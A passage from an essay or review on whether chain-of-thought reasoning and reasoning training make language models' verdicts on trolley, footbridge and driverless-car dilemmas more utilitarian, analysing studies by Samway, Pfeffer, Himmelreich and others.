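The reasoning-effort setting that some developers provide is the closest thing to a real deadline. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested it on two OpenAI models and six reasoning tasks, and found that it limits the length of the reasoning but doesn't control how the model distributes its effort within that limit. A low limit would then matter only for questions on which the model would otherwise have written more.

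Cognitive load is harder to reproduce in a language model. An experimenter could make a model insert digits between the steps of its reasoning, but the earlier steps would stay in the text, where the model could still use them. A person who forgets a step of their reasoning has no such record. The digits would interfere mainly by using up part of a limited token budget.

The objection to haste instructions has limits. If a model is free to reason before it answers, an instruction to hurry might make it write less, which would change the computation. Some designs also do more computation between readable words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that a model that drafts text through repeated revisions has up to 28.6 times the serial depth of a comparable ordinary model if its intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. An instruction can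 also change an answer without changing the amount of computation, because it is part of the text that the model continues.

### Five explanations of a utilitarian shift

Suppose a model endorses the push in 20 of 100 direct answers and in 50 of 100 answers that follow a chain of thought. Reasoning has made its answers more utilitarian, and there are at least five possible explanations.

Two processes might compete inside the model, much as Greene believes they do in people. A quick process would oppose pushing the man off the footbridge, and written reasoning would give a slower process the steps it needs to overcome that opposition. Reasoning should then shift answers most in high-conflict dilemmas such as this one. The switch case is a poor comparison for testing this, because models may already accept pulling the lever. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*,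 found that four OpenAI models endorsed pulling it in 94% to 100% of runs when the prompt described the case in full, which leaves little room for reasoning to raise the rate. A fair comparison needs a dilemma that provokes little aversion but still divides the model's direct answers.

Training on mathematics could also make models more inclined to count lives. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, suggest that more logical models may be more susceptible to the arithmetic of utilitarianism. A model rewarded in training for turning word problems into sums may do the same with the footbridge dilemma and calculate a net gain of four lives. Research on gambling offers indirect support. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that thinking pushes models towards the option with the higher expected value, such as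 a 10% chance of $100 (worth $10 on average) over a certain $5. They did not test whether training on mathematics was the cause.

Other evidence suggests that models find it harder to count people. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark that instructs models to apply particular moral principles, reports that most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 when the principles put avoiding direct personal harm first. Scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 when models had to minimise the proportion of people harmed. If mathematics training does explain the shift, the extra endorsements should come from reasoning chains that compare the numbers, and models with more of this training should shift further.

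A third possibility is that the model imitates human writing. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the people who wrote the training text were subject to the processes that Haidt and Greene describe. A model might have learned that people who write "let me think this through" often go on to endorse the push, and continue the text the same way. It might also have learned the theory itself. Many papers say that reflection makes people more utilitarian, and a model that imitated those papers could show a much larger effect than the human experiments do. If the model is imitating, its verdict should depend on whose way of thinking the text resembles, and only a little on the number of reasoning tokens.

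Reasoning might instead reduce safety refusals. For example, a model might give 20 endorsements, 20 rejections and 60 refusals in 100 direct answers, but 50 endorsements and 50 rejections in 100 answers after reasoning. Endorsements would rise from 20% to 50% of all answers but remain half of the verdicts. If this explanation is right, the shift should disappear when researchers exclude refusals. Fewer refusals cannot explain every difference between models, however. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning-trained model, rejected the push in at least 97% of runs under all four of his wordings, so at most 3% of runs under any wording could have been refusals.

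Finally, the model might reach a verdict before it writes any reasons, and then compose reasons to fit, like the lawyer in Haidt's analogy. Language models can write this way when a prompt requires it. In *GEMS* (2026), a prompt for the trolley problem fixed the conclusion "Pull the lever" and had a model continue from "Firstly,". The model supplied a utilitarian argument about a net gain of four lives. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some of the 13 models it examined gave justifications typical of advanced moral development for choices typical of a less advanced stage. The reasons may have come after the verdict, or the models may merely have picked up a style of moral talk.

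If the verdict comes before the reasoning, the reasoning cannot have caused the shift from 20 endorsements to 50. Something else must have, such as the words "think step by step" in the prompt or, if the comparison is between two models, a difference in training. Changing the content of the reasoning should then not change the verdict.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Counting refusals separately distinguishes the refusal explanation from each of the other four. If the share of endorsements among actual verdicts still rises, fewer refusals cannot fully explain the rise. This test can mislead when refusals are common, because the few remaining answers may be unusual. Under the original wording of the footbridge question, OpenAI's reasoning-trained model o3-mini refused in 86% of Himmelreich's runs, said no in 12% and yes in 2%, so one verdict in seven was an endorsement.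 When the prompt described the case, the model never refused and endorsed the push in 71% of runs. A wording that the model answers both with and without reasoning is therefore safer.

Researchers can alter the reasoning to distinguish a fixed verdict from competition, counting or imitation. They could replace a chain in which the model argued for the push with one that argued against it, remove any stated conclusion so the model can't copy it, and ask for the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasons. The other three explanations predict that it will often change, because in each of them the written reasoning helps produce the verdict.

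An experimenter can distinguish imitation from both competition and counting by asking the model to answer as a reflective person would, but without writing out any reasoning. The model would give a one-token verdict on the push, first as a thoughtful person and then as an impulsive one, making a single pass each time. If reflection matters because it provides extra steps or because the model works through the numbers in writing, the two verdicts should be about the same. Imitation predicts more endorsements from the thoughtful character. Nunes and colleagues make a related distinction between the answer a hurried human would give and the answer of something that haste cannot affect.

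Competition and counting are harder to tell apart. The most direct test would train one copy of a model to reason about mathematics and another to reason at similar length about something without numbers, such as interpreting contracts. Reasoning should then make only the first copy much more willing to push the man if counting explains the shift, but both copies if competition does. Training can change moral verdicts. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to push models towards utilitarian or deontological answers, though it rewarded the moral answers themselves.

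An easier test would vary the number of people on the track. A model that only counts lives should refuse to push one man to save one other, and agree as soon as the push would save two. The small thinking model that Tak and colleagues studied in detail behaved much like this with money, switching sharply to the gamble once its expected value passed the certain amount. If an aversion to pushing competes with the benefit, endorsement of the push should rise more gradually with the number saved, and the model's answers to the same question should differ most often where the two are nearly balanced. That pattern would not establish two separate processes, because the single network that Leibo and colleagues describe could also produce it.

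## Prompt experiments that vary whether reasons or the verdict come first

A language model's written reasons can influence its verdict only if they come first. Experimenters can therefore test whether those reasons matter by asking the same model to give them before the verdict in some prompts and after it in others, then comparing the verdicts. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and other developers, and also classified the models' reasons.

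### The driverless-car vignettes

Samway and colleagues wrote 640 vignettes modelled on the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars. In each one, a car with failed brakes is about to kill one of two groups of one to five people, and the model must answer A or B to say which group the car should save. The people differ in age, gender, fitness or social status (doctor, executive, criminal or homeless person). The groups are equal in size in some vignettes, such as four boys and four elderly men, and unequal in others, such as one girl and five elderly women.

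Under the Reason-then-Decide prompt, a model wrote its step-by-step thoughts under the heading "Scratchpad" and then a letter under the heading "Decision". The Decide-then-Reason prompt reversed this order. When the researchers only swapped the two headings, the models still overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first, so the researchers changed "Scratchpad" to "Reasoning" in the Decide-then-Reason prompt. The prompts therefore differ in one word as well as in order, and that word clearly affects how models respond. Most models judged every vignette five times under each prompt.

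After reading roughly 100 responses, the researchers drew up a list of 16 rationales, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. Consequentialist theories, such as utilitarianism, judge acts by their outcomes. The consequentialist rationales include saving the most lives, saving those with the longest life ahead of them and saving those who will contribute most to society. The deontological ones include treating everyone as equals, protecting the vulnerable, following the law and choosing at random. The researchers then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the rationales in each piece of reasoning from most to least relevant.

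To check the judge, one graduate student labelled 64 responses and another labelled eight of those. The judge's precision was 0.845, so about 85% of the rationales it listed were also on the students' lists. Its recall, the share of the students' rationales that it found, was 0.859. The F1 score, which combines the two for each response, averaged 0.820. This is good agreement for 16 categories. But all the checked responses came from two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and gave reasons before the verdict. The check therefore doesn't cover reasons given after a verdict, although the main result depends on comparing the two orders.

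### How the two measures work

The larger-group measure, which Samway and colleagues call "utility", uses only the vignettes with groups of unequal size. It divides the number of extra people a model saved by the number of extra people it could have saved. A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, one that always saves the smaller group scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores about 0.5.

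The rationale gap is the consequentialist share of a model's rationales minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a model must choose between saving one executive and saving five homeless people. It writes that all lives are equal, that five deaths are worse than one and that homeless people are especially vulnerable, and then saves the five. The second reason is consequentialist and the other two are deontological, so a plain count gives a gap of 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33.

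The researchers weighted rationales by the judge's ranking instead of using a plain count. The first got a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, which add up to 11/6. If the judge ranks the number of deaths second, the gap is (1/2 − 1 − 1/3) ÷ (11/6) = −0.45. Ranking it third gives −0.64, and ranking it first gives +0.09. The same three reasons can count as mostly deontological or slightly consequentialist, depending on how the judge orders them. This problem is smaller in practice because responses averaged only 1.72 rationales.

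### More people saved, for less consequentialist reasons

When models reasoned before giving a verdict, the larger-group measure rose from 0.641 to 0.792, averaged over all models, but the rationale gap fell from 0.230 to 0.052. Both changes appeared in all four kinds of vignette.

| Vignettes varying | Larger-group measure, verdict first | Larger-group measure, reasons first | Rationale gap, verdict first | Rationale gap, reasons first |
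|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.610 | 0.783 | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Gender | 0.672 | 0.820 | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| Social status | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| Fitness | 0.648 | 0.795 | 0.243 | 0.028 |
| All | 0.641 | 0.792 | 0.230 | 0.052 |

The average gap of 0.052 means a nearly even split, with about 53% of the weight on consequentialist rationales. The claim in the paper's abstract that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles therefore overstates the average. The stated reasons did move towards deontology, however, while the verdicts became more utilitarian, at least in the sense that they saved more people.

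This can happen because many consequentialist reasons support saving a particular kind of person over the larger group. A model that has already chosen one doctor over five criminals can justify its choice by what the doctor will contribute to society. If the model instead begins by writing that all lives are equal, it gives a deontological reason but loses its grounds for preferring the doctor. The only remaining difference is the number of lives, which is a reason to save the criminals.

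The study's correlations fit this explanation. Models that appealed more often to equality or to the number of lives also tended to save the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to decide first relies on associations it has learned with different kinds of people, then constructs a consequentialist justification. They did not test this hypothesis.

The vignettes with equal groups may also have contributed, since they count towards the rationale gap but not towards the larger-group measure. A model that reasons first about two homeless people and two executives may find no reason to prefer either group, and in one published example a model called a coin flip morally preferable. A model that has already picked a group has to justify its choice, which it can't do by saying that "all lives are equal". Every model's reasons were more deontological for equal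 groups than for unequal ones.

Some of the apparent contradiction comes from the labels. Samway and colleagues classify equality as deontological, but utilitarians also hold that everyone's welfare counts equally. They classify rewarding people for past contributions as consequentialist, although saving someone cannot change what that person has already done. If equality were classified as consequentialist, the drop in the rationale gap could be much smaller. Reasoning also doesn't always make the reasons more deontological, since the reasoning-trained models in the same paper gave more consequentialist reasons than comparable ordinary models.

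### Whether the reasons explain the verdicts

Reasons given before the verdict generally correlated more strongly with the larger-group measure than reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that a chain of thought reveals more about how a model decides than an explanation written later. That is plausible, but the correlations compare whole models rather than individual answers and, as the researchers acknowledge, do not establish a cause. More capable models saved the larger group more often under both prompts. If these models also write more about equality, then writing about equality would correlate with saving the larger group even if it had no influence on the verdict.

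Individual examples can also go the other way. One model, choosing whether to save five men or five homeless people, reasoned that saving the group of higher social standing might be marginally preferable, but then saved the homeless people.

Reasoning first might also have reduced a bias towards one of the letters. Some models tend to pick A, or B, regardless of which group it represents. Samway and colleagues measured how often models kept to the same choice when the two options swapped places, and found that models that did so more often also scored much higher on the larger-group measure. This is to be expected, because a model that always answers A saves the larger group only half the time. Suppose that some answers depended only on the letter and all the others saved the larger group. If the share of letter-driven answers fell from 72% to 42%, the larger-group measure would rise from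 0.64 to 0.79 without any change in the model's moral preferences. The real bias is unlikely to be that simple, but the example shows that better attention to the question could raise the measure just as more utilitarian preferences could.

### Why the car is not the footbridge

In the driverless-car vignettes, somebody dies whichever answer the model gives, and neither answer involves using one person's death as a means of saving others. Many people who would never push a man off a footbridge would agree that a car should spare five people rather than one, so saving the larger group is weak evidence of utilitarianism. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o always endorsed pulling the lever in the fully described switch case but never endorsed the push.

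The vignettes also test a different conflict from the one in Greene's theory, which is between an aversion to killing and the number of lives at stake. If Samway and colleagues' hypothesis is right, a model's quick answers to the car vignettes favour doctors or young people, and reasoning leads it to treat people equally instead. Reasoning could have this effect on the car vignettes without changing the model's verdict on the footbridge case.

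The researchers also retried any response that was a refusal or had the wrong format, up to ten attempts in total. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, but a few needed many more. Because refusals were not counted in the totals, a fall in refusals could not alone have raised the larger-group measure. Retrying could still have changed the mix of answers, since a model that refuses nine times and answers on the tenth may not give a typical verdict. Small changes to the prompt could have a fairly large effect on how often models responded, so this selection effect may have differed between the two prompts.

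### The same reversal with everyday disputes

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) reversed the order of reasons and verdict for less dramatic cases. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict.

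Asking four models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of their verdicts on 100 unaltered posts. The rate was 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21% for GPT-4.1, 27% for DeepSeek V3 and 30% for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of these changes are random, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 8.3% of cases when given the same prompt three times. That baseline is probably too low for these posts, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected them so that GPT-4.1 had blamed the writer, the other party, both and neither equally often. This selection gives extra weight to borderline cases, where verdicts change most easily.

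In another comparison, they kept the verdict first but moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model. This changed 22.5% of the verdicts, almost as many as putting the reasons first did. A high rate of changed verdicts therefore doesn't show that the reasoning caused the changes.

When the explanation came first, the share of verdicts that put all the blame on one side fell from 71.0% to 67.2%, whereas moving the instructions raised it to 78.8%. Writing an explanation first may make models a little more willing to spread the blame or to blame nobody. The experiment shows that the order of explanation and verdict can matter, but it doesn't show that reasoning favours the greater good, because neither kind of verdict is utilitarian or deontological.

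### Prompts scored against a correct answer

Most other comparisons of direct answers with step-by-step prompts test whether reasoning helps a model agree with human labels. An early one, *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), tested Google's Flan-PaLM on questions that pair two short scenarios. For example, one person drives very fast on a racetrack and another drives very fast in the suburbs, and the model must identify which act, if either, is clearly wrong. Flan-PaLM scored 57.09% when it answered directly and 53.18% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step."

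Ma and colleagues then had the model pose counterfactual questions about each scenario, answer them, summarise its conclusions and choose the best summary before it answered. In a scenario about cutting many children's hair, for instance, the model asked why the person had done it and whether the children were happy with the result. This method raised accuracy to 66.15%. The ordinary step-by-step prompt, which had lowered accuracy without examples, improved it when the model first saw five examples with reasoning written by the researchers. The model then scored 75.31%, compared with 68.04% for direct answers with the same five questions as examples.

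The thought-experiment prompt's advantage did not appear in newer models. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompt styles on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. On short questions about whether an act is acceptable, the thought-experiment prompt often used more than 2,500 tokens per question and was less accurate than shorter prompts. GPT-4.1 did best when told to make a plan and then follow it, reaching 96% accuracy with 642 tokens. Claude and Gemini did about as well with a plain request for an answer as with any other prompt. The newer models may already answer such easy questions correctly, which leaves little for reasoning to improve. Thomas and colleagues tested the prompts that use the most tokens on only 50 to 100 of these questions per model, and they caution that better-designed deliberation might do better.

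In a small, informal test of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy and the model's stated confidence both tended to fall as the prompts called for more reasoning. The experimenter tried four prompts on 100 questions from each of three sets. The prompts called for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, an argument against the model's first intuition, or two passes in which the model challenged its own reasoning before deciding. Two of them told the model to attack its own answer, and that instruction may have led it to change correct answers. An earlier, more adversarial version of the two-pass prompt scored only about 30% on one set of questions, and softening the wording raised this to between 60% and 70%.

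The most favourable evidence for reasoning comes from Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*. They tested 12 open models on four sets of moral questions, asking either for a label alone or for free reasoning followed by a label. Reasoning raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, after controlling for the model and the set of questions. A prompt to reason from first principles raised it by 7.3 points. In a preliminary test with two of the models, a prompt to focus on consequences gave less consistent results than the first-principles prompt.

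None of these scores can show whether a model became more utilitarian. Suppose a model corrects ten answers by recognising that a promise is binding, and another ten by recognising that an act would prevent great harm. It gets 20 more answers right, but it has not moved towards utilitarianism or deontology.

Other researchers score the explanation instead of the verdict. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, report that step-by-step prompts raised models' scores on an audit of ethical reasoning that covers qualities such as rigour, breadth and depth. GPT-4o scored the answers in their main comparison of seven models and ranked its own first. Even if the scores are accurate, a model could raise its score by defending the same verdict with better arguments, which is what Haidt expects people to do when they reason.

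## Comparisons of reasoning-trained models with ordinary models

Some researchers change the prompt to reverse the order of reasons and verdict, using the same model. Others compare a reasoning-trained model with an ordinary one. The best-known of these comparisons led to the claim that AI is going through a "utilitarian turn".

### GPT-4o and o1-mini

Pfeffer and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2024, the ordinary GPT-4o and the reasoning-trained o1-mini. Their prompt for the switch case began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" They then asked for a yes or no and for the number of people who would die, as a check that the model had understood. In the other prompt, they named the Footbridge Dilemma and asked about pushing the person. Neither prompt described the case. They sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times.

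| Case and model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

In an evasive answer, the model discussed the dilemma without deciding, and in a refusal it declined to answer. With refusals excluded, o1-mini endorsed the push in 60% of its answers and GPT-4o in none.

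Pfeffer and colleagues call this clear evidence of a systematic shift in ethical stance. They suggest that more logical models may tend to decide by counting lives, and they ask whether OpenAI's developers had introduced their own moral views. They add that o1-mini may use its extra processing to give more consistent answers. They tested only two models and one wording per case, and they present the paper as a call for more research.

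One wording is weak evidence for the claim, because a model's answer can change with the wording. Two of the three researchers, Krügel and Uhl, had already seen this happen in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), written with Ostermaier. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on how they phrased essentially the same question.

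The choice of o1-mini may matter too. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) gave many models dilemmas about driverless cars and measured how strongly the size of a group affected whom they saved. The effect was close to its maximum of 1.0 for o1-mini and about 0.7 for the GPT-4o models. The full-sized o1, which is also reasoning-trained, followed the same pattern as the GPT-4o models, so a comparison between GPT-4o and o1 might have shown a much smaller shift.

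### Four wordings of the same question

Himmelreich repeated the experiment in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he tested o3-mini, its closest successor, along with the larger reasoning-trained model o3. He compared them with GPT-4o and with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller ordinary model that Pfeffer and colleagues had not tested.

He began with the original prompts, again sending each one 1,000 times. On the switch case, GPT-4o answered yes in 30.3% of runs, o3 in 87.2% and o3-mini in 100%, so the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning-trained models remained. But GPT-4o-mini, which had no reasoning training, answered yes in 99.2% of runs, the same rate as o1-mini.

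Nine days later he ran four wordings 100 times each. The first was the original, the second asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", and the third described the case in full instead of naming it. The fourth, an impersonal wording, named the case but asked whether it was morally permissible to pull the lever or push the person. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model endorsed the sacrifice.

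| Case and model | Original | Answers reversed | Case described | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

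In the switch case, the gap that Pfeffer and colleagues found between the two kinds of model depended on how they worded the prompt. When the prompt describes the case or puts the question impersonally, all four models endorse pulling the lever almost every time.

### How much the refusals explain

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate on the switch case to safety refusals, which he thinks were triggered by the words "Should I". In the 100 runs with the original wording, GPT-4o said yes 14 times and no 17 times, gave 48 evasive answers and refused 21 times. Many of the evasive answers began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. Like Pfeffer and colleagues, he did not count these as refusals. Counting them would have raised the refusal rate in his larger run from 13.7% to 43.6%.

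Pfeffer and colleagues found that o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis 28 times and directed the user to mental health services. A safety filter might understandably react to a user who asks whether to push someone off a bridge. GPT-4o stopped refusing or evading when it was given a described case or an impersonal question about the switch.

Refusals are only part of the explanation. In the larger run, GPT-4o answered yes 303 times and no 207 times, so only 59% of its verdicts were utilitarian. If refusals had merely hidden a consistent utilitarian verdict, nearly all of these answers should have been yes. When Himmelreich asked "Should you pull the lever?" instead of "Should I", GPT-4o stopped refusing, but it answered yes in only 38 runs and no in 59. The wording evidently affected GPT-4o's verdicts as well as how often it refused.

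In another prompt, he asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever, so "yes" meant leaving it alone and "no" meant pulling it. GPT-4o answered "no" 55 times and "yes" once, and gave 44 evasive answers. It had also mostly answered "no" to "Should you pull the lever?", where "no" meant leaving it alone, so under some wordings it may be biased towards the word "no" itself.

GPT-4o-mini did worse when the answers were reversed so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. It said yes in 91 of 100 runs, although it had endorsed pulling the lever under every other wording. Its 99.2% is therefore weaker evidence against Pfeffer and colleagues than it looks, because a tendency to say yes could have produced much of it. The reasoning-trained models handled the reversal well: o3-mini chose "No, pull the lever" every time, and o3 did so in 89 runs and never chose the other answer. Himmelreich concludes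 that reasoning makes answers to the switch case more robust rather than more utilitarian, and this test is some of his best evidence.

### The same prompt nine days later

GPT-4o answered yes to the original switch prompt 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time on 14 March, although Himmelreich used the same model version, settings and wording. A drop that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. In the first session, the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the 1,000 requests.

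He suspects a change in the safety filters or other software that OpenAI runs around the model. OpenAI's replies include a code that identifies this software, but he did not record it and so cannot check. The breakdown of the answers supports his suspicion. The share of evasions and refusals rose from 49% to 69% between the two sessions. Among the answers that gave a verdict, 57% were yes in the original data of Pfeffer and colleagues, 59% on 5 March and 45% on 14 March. The last figure comes from only 31 verdicts, too few to show that the balance of yes and no had changed.

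A researcher who tested one model on the first date and an identical model on the second could have reported a 16-point difference between them. Excluding refusals and evasions would have helped here. Alternating between the models on the same day is safer, because a change in the surrounding software might also alter which questions get a verdict.

### The footbridge difference

The footbridge results give more support to Pfeffer and colleagues. GPT-4o hardly ever refused to answer, so its 0% rates reflect rejections of the push. The reasoning-trained models mostly refused the original prompt, which makes their 2% and 5% rates hard to interpret. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini never refused, and 71% of its verdicts endorsed the push. o3 endorsed the push 43 times, rejected it 27 times and refused to answer 30 times, so 61% of its verdicts were utilitarian. Neither of the ordinary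 models ever endorsed the push under this wording.

The impersonal wording, which asked whether pushing was morally permissible, complicates the comparison. o3 said yes in 9 runs and no in 88. GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, was now the most utilitarian of the four, at 92%. Himmelreich says he doesn't know what to make of GPT-4o-mini.

He treats the wordings as different ways of getting at the same attitude, but "should I push?" and "is it permissible to push?" are different questions. Many people regard a sacrifice as permissible without thinking that anyone has to make it. GPT-4o-mini's answers fit that view, but o3 advised pushing the man far more often than it called the push permissible, even though an act that someone should do must at least be permissible. The prompts also differed in that one described the case and the other only named it, which may explain o3's answers. He did not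 include a prompt that described the footbridge case and then asked about permissibility, which would have separated the two effects.

About half of the people surveyed by Awad and colleagues endorsed the push. The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, at 43% and 71%, are closer to this split than GPT-4o, which never endorses the push when the case is described. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet firmly rejected the push, while a significant share of people favoured it. Reasoning models may endorse the push more often because their reasoning leads to utilitarian conclusions, or because reasoning training weakens a strict rule against harming people that ordinary chat models learn.

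### Six matched pairs

A better comparison would match each reasoning-trained model with the most similar ordinary model. Samway and colleagues did this for six pairs, using their driverless-car vignettes. In the table, the larger-group measure is 1 for a model that always saves the larger group, and a higher rationale gap means a larger share of consequentialist reasons.

| Ordinary model → reasoning-trained model | Larger-group measure | Rationale gap |
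|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | −0.09 → 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off → on | 0.92 → 0.94 | −0.04 → 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on | 0.95 → 1.00 | −0.23 → −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

The larger-group measure rose in all six pairs, by 0.13 on average (*p* = 0.043). The rationale gap rose in five of them, by 0.16 on average across all six (*p* = 0.041). The exception was DeepSeek R1, whose reasons were slightly less consequentialist than those of DeepSeek V3.

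Both results only just reach the usual threshold for significance, and the test assumes that the six pairs are independent, although they are related. All six reasoning-trained models come from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Two of the pairs use Qwen 3, and DeepSeek made the two R1 Llama models by training Llama on text that R1 generated.

Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make reasoning models better at numerical trade-offs. But the largest rises in the larger-group measure, 0.29 and 0.25, came from the R1 Llama models, which learned to reason by imitating R1's text. These models may have learned R1's approach to such questions along with its step-by-step reasoning.

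### What a matched pair controls for

If a reasoning-trained model and an ordinary model are about the same size and started from similar training data, neither factor is likely to explain much of the difference between them. GPT-4o and o1-mini may differ in size or starting data, so comparing them could not rule out these explanations. The Qwen 3 pairs are the most closely matched, because each compares a single model with its thinking mode on and off.

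Samway and colleagues told the ordinary models to think step by step before choosing, but asked the reasoning-trained models only for a decision, since these reason anyway. Both models in each pair therefore wrote out their reasoning first, so the study compares prompted reasoning with trained reasoning, rather than reasoning with no reasoning. This could understate the total effect of reasoning, because the ordinary models already had any benefit that prompting provides.

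The settings differed as well. A model's temperature controls how random its choice of words is, and a lower temperature makes likely words even likelier. Samway and colleagues ran the ordinary models at 1.0 and the reasoning-trained ones at 0.6, which their developers recommend. Suppose that a model at temperature 1.0 has an 80% chance of writing the letter for the larger group and a 20% chance of writing the other. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). At 0.6 the chance of saving the larger group is then

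0.8^(1/0.6) ÷ (0.8^(1/0.6) + 0.2^(1/0.6)) ≈ 0.91.

The larger-group measure would rise from 0.80 to 0.91 with no change in the model's preferences. The real effect is harder to predict, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes the letter, and temperature affects the reasoning too. But the calculation shows that a difference in settings could account for a rise as large as the one Samway and colleagues found.

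Some of the rise probably reflects competence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58, not far above chance, so it could have improved a lot just by reading the options more accurately. In the three pairs where the ordinary model scored above 0.9, the reasoning-trained model scored only 0.02 to 0.05 higher.

The rationale gap could be affected by the length of the text the judge read. For ordinary models, the judge read a short scratchpad. For reasoning-trained models, it read the reasoning they produce unprompted, which is often much longer. A model that reasons at length about one girl and five elderly women will probably mention the numbers somewhere, whether or not they determine its answer, and this could make its reasons look more consequentialist.

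### Similar shifts without reasoning training

Developers fine-tune models in several stages, any of which might alter their moral verdicts. Samway and colleagues also compared four ordinary models after supervised fine-tuning and again after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In DPO, it sees pairs of answers to the same request and learns to make the preferred one more likely. Neither stage is designed to teach a model to reason at length.

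DPO nevertheless raised the larger-group measure in all four models. The measure rose from 0.59 to 0.65 in AllenAI's OLMo 2 13B, from 0.80 to 0.88 in AllenAI's Tülu 3 70B, and from 0.50 to 0.62 in AMD's Instella 3B. Instella's rise is close to the average of 0.13 for the six reasoning pairs, and the other two are roughly half that average. A model can therefore become more inclined to save the larger group without reasoning training, perhaps because people who rate answers tend to prefer those that save more lives.

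DPO usually made the models' reasons more deontological, lowering the rationale gap by 0.12 in OLMo 2 32B, 0.15 in OLMo 2 13B and 0.05 in Tülu 3 70B. In Instella 3B, the smallest model, the gap rose by 0.07, meaning its reasons became more consequentialist. Reasons also mostly became more consequentialist in the six reasoning pairs. Reasoning training and DPO may therefore have different effects on the reasons models give, even though both lead models to save the larger group more often. This evidence is tentative because it comes from only four DPO models and six reasoning pairs.

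The result complicates comparisons of finished products such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. These two models differ in both fine-tuning and reasoning training, and OpenAI has not published versions that differ in only one of the two.

### Legal instructions and an organ transplant

Writing as legal scholars, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested in *Human Realignment* whether written principles could steer GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini. Their reason was that a judge who uses a language model for advice needs it to apply the values in the law, whatever its own leanings. The models judged 41 dilemmas, either without guidance or with one of three instructions. The first told them to treat human dignity as absolute and forbade them to weigh lives against each other, the second told them to save as many lives as possible, and the third told them to respect dignity but allowed them to balance it against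 the number of lives saved.

Without guidance, o3-mini chose to intervene in 76% of runs and GPT-4 in 79%. GPT-3.5 intervened in only 54%, but it declined to answer in 24%. Among runs that produced a verdict, the rates were 76% for o3-mini, 82% for GPT-4 and 70% for GPT-3.5, which puts the reasoning-trained model, o3-mini, between the two ordinary ones. These averages are a rough measure of utilitarian leanings, because not all 41 dilemmas involve sacrificing one person for others. In some, saving five people means losing the Mona Lisa or one's own life savings.

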